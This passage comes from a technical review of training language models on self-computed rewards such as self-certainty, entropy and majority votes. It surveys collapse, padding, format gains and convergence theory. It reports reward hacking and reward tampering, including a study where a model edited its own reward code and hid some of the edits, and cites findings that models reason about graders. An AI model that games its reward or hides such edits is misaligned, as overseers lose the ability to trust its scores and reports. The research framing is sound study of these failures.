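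This is a good argument against inferring a motive from a training method, but it doesn't justify self-computed rewards, because scorer shift doesn't require a motive. The model in the earlier example raised the score of its own wrong answer with a single parameter, which can't plan anything. Even if reward only strengthens whatever came before it, it can still strengthen confident errors.

There are also reasons to think that some models will come to pursue reward. A training algorithm that doesn't plan can produce a network that does. Suppose a network with a memory plays a slot machine with two levers, sees its past winnings, and trains on many games in which the better lever changes without warning. It can learn to switch levers after a few losses, and to keep doing so once its parameters stop changing. Its past rewards then guide its choice of action.

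Language models have also read a great deal about graders and tests before reinforcement learning starts, so they may reason about the grader early enough for training to reinforce that reasoning. *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* addresses a related idea, that training on diverse tasks may favour reward-seeking because it is useful in all of them. This effect depends on whether what the model learns on one task carries over to others.

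But other motives would fit the same training. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, reinforcement learning could favour a model that pursues reward, one with a patchwork of habits, or one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal, since all three can behave in ways that score well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that some motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. A follow-up to the selection model, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that models that behave identically in training can behave very differently in deployment if their motives differ.

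Early experiments found that deliberate-looking tampering was possible but rare. In 2024, Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded flattery and then more serious cheating, and afterwards gave it access to a copy of its own reward code. The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the edit in seven of those. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Anthropic had told the models that they were in training and given them a hidden scratchpad for planning, so these numbers are not estimates of how ordinary models behave.

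More recent evidence is harder to dismiss. In joint work from 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research studied models that form beliefs about what a grader rewards and act on those beliefs. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training, and that the resulting models may act against their developers' intentions if they believe doing so will earn more reward.

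Even this doesn't establish the model's underlying motive. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other goal, and OpenAI's definition covers both. Written reasoning isn't a reliable measure either, since a model can act on a belief about the grader without stating it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 late in its reinforcement learning. Some readers took this reasoning as a sign that the model simply sought reward in each episode, but one of the researchers replied that the correct reading was "we can't tell what it is".

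A better test is to change what a model believes the grader rewards, keep the task the same, and see whether its behaviour follows the belief. Under a confidence reward, this would mean that the model believes certainty earns reward and chooses its text accordingly. None of the collapses described so far requires this. If it happened, removing the link between score and reward might not be enough. Africa and Ting warn that a model aware of its situation could inflate its grades to influence other decisions, such as whether its developers deploy it.

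## Rewarding the model's confidence

Confidence rewards are a good test of these ideas because the reward is computed from the model's own probabilities and several groups have continued the training until it failed. Zhao and colleagues' version, Intuitor, is ordinary GRPO with self-certainty as the reward instead of a score from an answer key.

### One training step of Intuitor

With the smaller models, each step starts with 128 of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. The model writes seven solutions to each problem, or 896 in total. The software computes the self-certainty of every solution and never checks the final answer.

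Suppose the seven solutions to one problem score 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25 and 26. The mean is 23 and the standard deviation is 2, so the advantages run from −1.5 to +1.5 in steps of 0.5. The update makes the three highest-scoring solutions more likely and the three lowest-scoring ones less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so an arithmetic slip in the top solution is reinforced as much as the correct steps around it. If the solution that scored 20 was the only correct one, the update penalizes the correct solution most.

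The updated model then writes and scores the solutions for the next 128 problems. After 58 steps, it has gone through the data about once.

### What Intuitor gained

The main results are for Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, meaning it has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. MATH500 and GSM8K test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, CRUXEval-O tests predicting a program's output, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge across many subjects.

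| Benchmark | Before training | Intuitor | GRPO with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| CRUXEval-O | 23.6% | 41.6% | 34.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.7% | 37.9% | 40.3% |

Rewarding the model's confidence, without using reference answers, produced about three quarters of the gain on MATH500 that rewarding correct answers did. It also improved the model more at code, although both methods trained only on mathematics. But the LiveCodeBench gain was sensitive to the KL penalty and disappeared without one.

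Other models gave similar results. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 63.6% to 75.0% with either Intuitor or true answers, and Qwen2.5-14B reached 77.0% with Intuitor and 75.8% with true answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, rose from 43.6% to 47.6% with Intuitor and to 49.4% with true answers.

With the original setup, the larger models' behaviour collapsed at the very start of training. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training strengthened this habit. Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and drew more samples per problem, and training then ran smoothly. They had not tuned the new settings, so the fix was fairly easy.

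Intuitor also failed on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which started near zero accuracy on MATH and stayed there, probably because it had not learned the chat format. Incomplete or confusing questions made models more likely to repeat themselves, and a model could become more confident in writing its own problem-like text than in answering. Zhao and colleagues report that this usually did little damage and that models recovered on cleaner data. They conclude that the method depends on the model already knowing enough about the subject to prefer better solutions.

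### Scoring well without answering better

Each confidence formula can rise in ways that have nothing to do with the quality of the answer.

The probability of a whole output falls as the output gets longer. A careful solution of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 0.37, while a bare guess of five tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.59. If the reward is the probability of the whole output, the guess gets a higher reward even though the model is less confident in each of its tokens.

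Averaging entropy over tokens removes this bias, but it also rewards the model for padding its solution with predictable text. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.3 per token, for a reward of −0.3. If the model then repeats its last sentence for another 300 tokens, at an entropy of 0.01 each, the average falls to about 0.08 and the reward rises to −0.08, even though the answer hasn't changed.

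Self-certainty is also an average, so padding can raise it too. It gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, so nearly all of the score comes from tokens that the model would never write. For example, suppose that in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two candidates have probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4 and each of the others has a probability of $10^{-12}$. The self-certainty is about 16.1. If the others fall to $10^{-15}$, it rises to about 23.0, even though the model is just as undecided between the two candidates.

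He and colleagues compared five self-computed rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems and tuning the settings for each reward separately. They tested the models on competition problems. The failures were much as the formulas would lead one to expect:

- With output probability as the reward, the answers became far too short.
- With negative token entropy, and with the average log-probability of the sampled tokens, the model padded its answers with repeated text.
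- With self-certainty, performance declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. The majority-vote reward behaved similarly.

He et al. suggest that correcting for length would probably help the probability reward. It would help with the short answers, but their average log-probability reward already corrects for length, and it failed because the outputs became repetitive. The length-corrected run by Zhao et al., described earlier, also ended with outputs that were too long.

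Zhao and colleagues got a more extreme result when they used negative entropy as the reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model that already repeated itself a good deal. After a few updates, it produced the same character whatever the prompt. This did not happen with the stronger Qwen2.5-3B. Over two passes through the data, the negative-entropy and self-certainty runs reached similar peaks, but the negative-entropy run then declined steadily while the self-certainty run stayed level.

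Self-certainty seems to be the safer choice in these two papers, but that may be partly because it has less effect. When He and colleagues varied the number of samples per problem, self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved much at any setting. The other confidence rewards collapsed sooner with 16 or more samples. Extra samples normally help by making the update less noisy, but if the reward favors the wrong behavior, a less noisy update moves the model toward that behavior faster.

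### Training on one problem at a time

Averages over thousands of problems can't show whether training corrects wrong answers or only strengthens existing preferences. He and colleagues therefore picked 25 problems at random from MATH500 and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one for 100 updates, with eight samples per update and average log-probability as the reward. They tracked each copy's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always takes the most probable next token.

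In 22 of the 25 runs, training did not change whether the greedy answer was correct, and the model became more confident in that answer. This is *sharpening*, which means concentrating probability on outputs the model already preferred. In the other three runs, two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

These cases differed in whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two runs that ended well, it mostly was, even while the greedy answer was still wrong. In the run that ended badly, it kept switching between right and wrong.

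Sharpening can change the greedy answer because choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always lead to the most probable output. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are five equally likely continuations, so each complete output has a probability of 0.12. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that output has a probability of 0.36. The greedy answer starts with A, but the most probable output starts with B, and a reward for probability will move the model towards it. If that output is correct, training fixes the greedy answer by reinforcing an output that was already the model's most probable.

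He and colleagues then trained copies on six problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and tested them on two other problems. Both test answers went from wrong to right. So training that reinforces a wrong answer to one problem can still help with another, perhaps because it makes the model more decisive in general. However, the model's confidence already pointed to the right answer on both test problems, which had also gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The result shows that sharpening spreads between problems, but this would presumably do harm on problems where the model's confidence pointed to the wrong answer.

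### The case for confidence

The argument for these methods is based on the fact that models are often more confident when they are right. Zhao and colleagues found that right solutions on MATH500 had significantly higher self-certainty than wrong ones. The separation was clearer after Intuitor training than after GRPO with true answers, even though Intuitor had raised the scores overall. When a model is mostly right, greater confidence raises its accuracy, as in the earlier ten-question example.

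Confidence training may also be a useful first stage. One pass of Intuitor followed by one pass of GRPO with true answers brought Qwen2.5-3B to 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes of GRPO. Summing the two methods' advantages in a single run did not help.

There is also a mathematical argument. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to explain why models can improve by judging themselves, as in the work of Yuan and colleagues. They replace the written grade with a simpler reward, the log-probability of the response. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes $n$ pairs of responses, and the next model learns to earn more of this reward while a KL penalty holds it near $\pi_t$. With $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty and perfect fitting, the known solution for a fixed reward gives

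$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta\big) = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round raises every probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. If $\beta$ is 1 and two answers start at 0.6 and 0.4, the first rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96.

Fu and colleagues measure how ready a model is for this process with a *policy condition number*:

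$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y^*_t(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y^*_t(x)$ is the model's own most likely response to the prompt $x$. A model that is certain of everything has a condition number of 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand responses has a condition number of 1,000. They prove that a single round can fail badly when this number is large. In the hardest cases, the share of prompts on which the new model fails is at least of the order of

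$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose among. Repeated rounds do better. The error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds.

The theorem defines "failure" as the model giving its own most likely response a probability of one half or less, whether or not that response is correct, so it does not guarantee that a weak model will become a good one. In the example above, a model whose most likely answer is wrong ends up giving that answer with probability 0.96, which is a success under this definition. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so with perfect fitting the answer that starts as the most likely always stays the most likely. In this theory, a "poor" starting model is one with low confidence in its most likely response, and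 a confidently wrong model counts as an excellent starting point.

The other assumptions also matter:

- All responses have the same length. This rules out the collapse towards short outputs that Zhao and colleagues observed with log-probability as the reward.
- The model's confidence in its favourite response never falls below some positive constant, for any prompt or round. With long outputs that constant can be minute. If every token of a 3,000-token solution has probability 0.99, the whole solution has a probability of about $10^{-13}$, and the condition number is over ten trillion.
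- The favourite response is always unique, and the set of available models includes the ideal result of the update. Fu and colleagues point out that assumptions like these are standard in learning theory, and they are less of a worry than the first two.

The theorem therefore fits the experiments better than its title suggests. It predicts that repeated training makes a model consistent with itself, and this happened in most of the 25 single-problem runs. Whether the model also becomes more accurate depends on how often its most probable answers were right before training, which the theory does not address.

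### Gains that do not last

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, followed several models for 80 steps of confidence training on MATH. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on MATH500 changed as follows:

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
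| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |

Four of the five models ended up performing worse than when they started. The exception had extra training in mathematics, which fits the view that rewarding confidence helps when a model already knows the subject.

The first row is hard to reconcile with Intuitor's published result. Both runs used the same model, training problems, reward and stated KL weight, and nearly the same number of samples per problem. But the Intuitor run finished its 58 steps at 61.2%, while this one was at 49.6% by step 60. Some difference in settings presumably explains the gap. Zhao and colleagues warn that self-certainty is a weak signal and makes training sensitive to settings. This is a serious problem for a developer without labels,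 since self-certainty may well rise in both runs.

The other two rewards, average log-probability and negative token entropy, had caused Qwen2.5-3B to collapse by steps 20 and 40 respectively. On Qwen3-4B, however, negative token entropy raised accuracy from 59.1% to 78.8% by step 80, while self-certainty lowered it. He and colleagues found the reverse order on another Qwen3 model, so it would be unwise to assume that any of these rewards is safe.

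Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by saying that the model went from underconfident to overconfident. In one of their examples, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B reached the right answer after about 2,900 tokens, began to check it by another method, and ran out of space before giving the answer in the required form. A model trained for 40 steps with the entropy reward solved the same problem directly. On another problem, the model was right at step 40, but at step 80 it added up a row of terms incorrectly and stated the result without checking it.

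They also counted 14 words that tend to mark a change of direction in reasoning, such as "but", "wait" and "maybe". In Qwen3-1.7B, these fell from 5.4% of the text to 3.4% over 80 steps of self-certainty training. A confidence reward would plausibly suppress these words, since they are often where the model is least certain. But in Qwen3-4B, their share stopped falling by step 40, at about 4.4%, and that model's accuracy on MATH500 still ended seven points down, so the loss of these words can't fully explain the drop in accuracy.

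### How much of the gain is format

Benchmarks usually require the final answer in a particular format, such as inside a box, and mark a correct answer as wrong if it isn't in that format. Base models often don't follow the format, so some of the improvement from confidence training could come from learning how to present answers.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by sorting Qwen2.5-3B's answers on about 495 of the MATH500 problems:

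| Step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Right answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The score rose by 28 problems in the first 20 steps, but the number of problems that the model actually solved fell by two. In this run, the whole gain was format. By step 40, the format was almost perfect and the model was solving 30 fewer problems than at the start. (The paper's text puts the total at step 40 at 235, but that is the number of wrong answers in its own table.)

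Several details of the Intuitor results also suggest that some of the gain came from learning format. Qwen2.5-3B reached 61.8% on MATH500 after only ten steps, slightly above its final 61.2%, and a model can learn format that quickly. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 9.0% to 53.0% on the same benchmark, but it had initially produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat prompts. On MMLU-Pro, the one benchmark that did not use the chat format, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose only from 29.7% to 31.0%. MMLU-Pro covers much more than mathematics, so this comparison is only suggestive.

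Some of the gains in code may also be of this kind. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B answered a programming problem at training steps 0, 10 and 20 by returning the template with its placeholder comment unchanged. At step 30 it wrote a program that didn't work, and at step 40 it wrote one that did. Attempting the problem is a useful improvement, but the model may already have been able to write the program before training.

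To test whether Intuitor's gains were trivial, Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on random rewards, giving each response 0 or 1 with equal probability. Performance fell severely, so GRPO training with just any reward would not have produced the same improvement on this model.

A random reward is a weak control, however. It is independent of the output, so its average policy gradient is zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias. Apart from side effects of clipping, the updates are pure noise, and noise alone can damage a model. Beating this control shows that self-certainty carries some information, but that information might be about format. A stricter control would reward any response that puts an answer in the box, right or wrong. Comparing self-certainty with that control would show how much it adds.

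Models that already follow instructions have less format left to learn, so they offer another test of whether the gains come from format. The results are mixed. Intuitor added four points to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score, which is hard to attribute entirely to format. But in the runs by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got worse from the first measurement onwards under all three rewards.

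Zhang and colleagues argue that the model's initial uncertainty is the deciding factor. They averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-trained version in different proportions, then trained each mixture on self-certainty. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-trained model had an initial entropy of at least 0.49 and improved considerably. The 20% mixture had an initial entropy of 0.44 and improved little or not at all. But a mixture with more of the instruction-trained model should also be better at format, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

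### Using self-certainty more selectively

There might be a better way to use self-certainty than averaging it. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026) starts from the collapses described earlier. On Qwen3-1.7B, mean self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while validation accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero over the same 50 steps.

The paper suggests that a solution can get a high average score because the model is extremely certain about some tokens, even if it is unsure about others. To test this, the researchers ranked each solution's tokens by self-certainty and used only one band as the reward. Rewarding the most certain tenth of the tokens produced fast early gains, then a large decline. Rewarding the least certain tenth kept more of the improvement, and accuracy ended at around 60%.

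Their method, SIF, compares solutions across the whole ranking. It takes ten windows, from the most certain tokens to the least certain, and one solution beats another only if it has the higher average in at least eight of them. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. The method leaves out very short solutions and skips problems where all rewards are equal.

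Across 12 benchmarks, this produced better models than Intuitor:

| Model | Before training | Intuitor, best checkpoint | SIF, last checkpoint | GRPO with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

The comparison favours Intuitor because it uses Intuitor's best checkpoint, which required a labelled validation set to choose, and SIF's last checkpoint, which needed no labels. For two of the models, SIF also beat training on true answers. This is surprising, and the settings may not have suited the GRPO baseline well.

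Simpler changes did not have the same effect. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most self-certain solutions in each group raised peak accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B to 75.89%, but accuracy fell to 6.14% by the end of training. Randomly discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of the solutions led to final accuracies of 0%, 3.12% and 15.14%. So neither the two-valued reward nor training on fewer solutions explains SIF's stability.

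SIF slows the decline without stopping it. Between the middle and the end of training, accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2% to 71.1% with SIF and from 68.6% to 24.6% with Intuitor. Requiring confidence throughout a solution makes it harder to win with a few very certain passages or a block of repeated text, but a wrong solution that is confident from beginning to end can still win every comparison. Such a solution can look thorough. In one of the paper's examples, an Intuitor model listed the divisors of 284 and checked them repeatedly but left out 142, even though it had already calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142. Its average self-certainty was 101.60, up from 93.74 at the best checkpoint.

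## Rewarding agreement among the model's own answers

A majority-vote reward depends only on final answers, so a model can't raise it by padding a solution with predictable text. Two groups developed methods for training on this reward at about the same time in 2025. Zuo and colleagues called theirs TTRL, for test-time reinforcement learning, because it trains the model on the unlabelled test questions. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, called theirs Self-Rewarded Training and mostly used ordinary training problems.

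### One step of majority-vote training

In each step of Self-Rewarded Training, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. For each problem, a program finds the most common answer, ignoring solutions without a readable one, and rewards the solutions that match it. After one policy-gradient update, the process repeats with the updated model and the next 16 problems.

Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions to 17 × 24 give 408, seven give 398 and five give other answers. Shafayat and colleagues compare each solution's reward with the average reward of the other 31, so the 20 solutions get advantages of about +0.39 and the other 12 get about −0.65. The vote adds almost no computation, because this kind of training already samples a group of solutions to each problem.

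The method relies on the vote being right more often than a single solution. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability 0.6, the majority of nine samples is right 73% of the time. If there are many possible answers, the right one can win with a much lower probability. With enough samples, an answer with probability 0.3 will almost always win if no other answer has more than 0.1. But voting tends to select the model's most probable answer even when it is wrong. If the right answer has probability 0.4 and a single wrong answer has 0.6, the majority of nine samples is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than a single sample.

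### If the majority answer never changes

He and colleagues start with a simplified version of the training. In each round the vote stays fixed, the KL penalty measures the distance from the policy at the start of that round, and training continues until it has fully optimised the objective. By the known solution for a fixed reward, every output that ends in the majority answer has its weight multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, and the other outputs keep theirs. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer before the round and $p'$ is its probability afterwards, then

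$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1 and $p$ starts at 0.6, the odds go from 1.5 to 4.1, 11.1 and 30.1, and $p$ rises to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. If the majority answer is wrong and the other is right, accuracy falls from 40% to 3% in three rounds.

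Penalties used in practice are much weaker than this. In their default runs, He and colleagues use no penalty but make only one update per vote, so the model moves only part of the way. The formula therefore predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

They then prove a convergence theorem that allows for partial updates. For a single prompt, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 under two assumptions:

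- The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
- Every update covers at least some fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to that round's optimum.

The remaining probability, $1-p$, is eventually multiplied in each round by at most $1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})$. If every update reaches the optimum, this factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$, or about 0.37 when $\beta$ is 1. In the limit, the model always gives the majority answer, but it still uses different solutions to reach that answer, in the same proportions as before training.

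He et al. checked these assumptions on four problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 samples per vote. The most common answer never changed, and within 50 steps it made up at least 98.5% of the samples for every problem. On one problem, its share rose from 6.6% to 99.0%.

Their usual training uses only eight samples per vote, which makes the majority less stable. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely one wins an eight-sample vote outright about 17% of the time and ties another 23% of the time. When two answers start with similar probabilities, luck in the early votes could decide which one becomes dominant.

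As long as the majority answer to each problem stays the same, there is no scorer shift, because a given solution earns the same reward before and after training. The model is in effect trained on a fixed answer key made from its own initial majority votes, including any mistakes. Its accuracy on the training problems should end up equal to the accuracy of the initial vote, which is usually higher than that of a single sample.

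Results from real runs differ from this prediction in both directions. He et al. applied TTRL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Before training, a vote among 1,024 samples scored 50.8%. After training, single answers averaged 68.1%, about five problems above the vote's score, which was the predicted ceiling. Longer runs on larger datasets can end with accuracy far below where it started.

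### Rising agreement and falling accuracy

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, the problem set they also used to compare confidence rewards. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training on the true answers. Then the vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell and fewer of the rewards agreed with the answer key.

They tried many settings to prevent this:

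- A KL penalty with $\beta$ at 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.
- More samples per problem brought the collapse forward, as they did for most of the confidence rewards. With 32 samples the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for one pass through the data.
- Splitting each batch into 64 tiny updates, all based on the same votes, caused a collapse within 20 steps.

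Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after around 1,000 training steps, or about four passes through the data.

Shafayat and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problems. Test accuracy roughly doubled, peaked between steps 400 and 600, and then fell, while a model trained on the true answers kept slowly improving. On MATH, an easier dataset, the decline began only after more than two passes through the data. The collapse came with sudden jumps in the vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model. The model then wrote essentially random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

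This is the constant policy where, according to the performative analysis, training can settle. The model can also earn the reward by giving the same answer to every prompt, since the vote checks only whether the answers to one prompt match. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

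A year later, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reported almost exactly this. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward, improved for a while and then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering 0 to every question. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water, it correctly calculated 68.4 g and then gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both solutions earned the full reward because all the other samples had also answered 0.

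The model could evidently still do the science, at least on these two questions. The vote doesn't depend on the reasoning, so training did not directly push the model either to damage its reasoning or to keep its answer consistent with it. This may be why one collapsed model wrote sensible solutions and the other wrote nonsense.

The convergence theorem can't explain this ending. Under the theorem, each question keeps its initial majority answer, but 0 was probably not the initial majority answer to the sucrose question, the wheel question and all the others. The votes must have changed during training, so there was a scorer shift. It may have started with hard problems, where the samples are so scattered that the leading answer has only a few per cent of them. A common answer such as 0 could win some of these votes by chance. Each win would make the model slightly more likely to answer 0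 to other questions, so 0 could win more votes there too. Neither paper tracked the votes closely enough to confirm this.

### Predicting how long a model will last

Some models train stably for much longer than others. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting improved only models with extra training in mathematics, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. In experiments by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. A 1.5B model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning remained stable throughout.

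He and colleagues measure this variation with the *model collapse step*, the step at which fewer than 1% of the vote's rewards agree with the answer key. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training on true answers. The models collapsed between steps 14 and 195, under settings chosen to make them collapse quickly. Finding the collapse steps for all seven models took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them on true answers. The collapse step also predicted the gains from that training better than the usual measure, which compares a model's success rate over 256 attempts with its success rate on one.

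This could be a way to choose a model for further training with little compute, but seven models is a small sample. He and colleagues describe the measure as needing no labels, but checking rewards against an answer key requires them. A developer without labels might instead watch for the vote reward to approach 1, though this also happens in harmless runs on small datasets. A late collapse also doesn't necessarily indicate a more capable model. Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B, perhaps because larger models fit noisy rewards more easily.

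### Small datasets and mostly wrong votes

To test the effect of dataset size, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 updates of 32 problems each, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but those with 512 or more showed reward hacking. When the researchers repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

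They suggest that a model can overfit a few problems with small, local changes, whereas a large dataset forces it to change its general behaviour. The KL divergence from the original model supports this to some extent, since it reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the stability of small test sets. Once all the samples for every problem agree, the advantages are zero and training effectively stops. With a large dataset, new problems keep arriving on which the samples disagree, so a shortcut that works on all of them can always earn more reward.

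If the second explanation is right, small datasets are safe largely because training on them stops changing the model. This suits TTRL, where the aim is to do well on a fixed set of questions, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to keep improving a model on ever more data. In another run, training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 without a collapse.

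The difficulty of the problems matters too. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, the model kept improving over three passes. Choosing the problems where the largest share of the model's answers agreed worked about as well as choosing by the true success rate, and it needs no labels.

In the most surprising run in this group, He et al. trained a model on majority votes that were nearly all wrong. They picked 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of 64 samples. During training, one or two votes were correct at a few early steps, and none were after step 100. The model grew more consistent in its wrong answers to these problems, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose.

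A model can therefore learn something useful from wrong votes, although this run doesn't show what. As with confidence rewards, some of the gain may come from format.

### How errors in the vote can cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* gives a more general explanation for why wrong votes do so little damage. The convergence theorem treats each problem separately, but a training step adds up the gradients from a batch and applies the sum to one shared set of parameters. In the paper's tests on two Qwen3 models, with 64 to 128 problems in a batch, nearly all of the change in the model's output on a problem came from the other problems, and the problem's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4%.

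A wrong vote therefore has little influence even on its own problem. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 problems where the samples included both right and wrong answers. The combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of these problems, according to a first-order estimate.

Whether wrong votes matter then depends on how their errors add up. For each problem, take the gradient that the vote produces and subtract the gradient that the true answer would have produced. The difference is zero if the vote is right. If it is wrong, the difference is an error vector, and *error coherence* is the extent to which the error vectors from different problems point the same way. For $B$ vectors of typical length $s$ and average pairwise alignment $\rho$, the length of the sum is given by

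$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B\,s^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)$$

The sum grows only like $\sqrt{B}$ if $\rho$ is zero, as in a random walk, but eventually grows in proportion to $B$ if $\rho$ is even slightly positive. In Qwen3-4B-Base, $\rho$ was about 0.022 for true-label gradients on problems where the vote was right.

Suppose a batch has 256 problems and the vote is wrong on 100 of them. To keep the numbers simple, let all the vectors have length 1, let the true-label gradients have a $\rho$ of 0.022, and let the errors be at right angles to the true-label update:

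| Batch size | Wrong votes | True-label update | Unaligned errors | Errors as aligned as the true gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100 | 41 | 10 | 18 |
| 25,600 | 10,000 | 3,800 | 100 | 1,490 |

With unaligned errors, the ratio of error to signal falls from about 0.24 to 0.03 as the batch grows, although 39% of the votes are wrong in both cases. With aligned errors, the ratio falls only from 0.43 to 0.39. A larger batch averages out mistakes specific to each problem but not a mistake that many problems share.

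The measured errors were nearly unaligned. Before training, their average alignment in Qwen3-4B-Base was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for gradients from purely random rewards.

### Comparing the updates directly

The paper also estimates the angle between the update from voted labels and the update from true labels. Even two true-label updates don't reach a cosine of 1 if they come from different problems. Their cosines ranged from 0.37 to 0.84 across the five models tested. The paper corrects for this by splitting the problems into two halves, A and B:

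$$c = \frac{\cos(\text{vote}_A,\ \text{true}_B)}{\sqrt{\cos(\text{true}_A,\ \text{true}_B)\,\cos(\text{vote}_A,\ \text{vote}_B)}}$$

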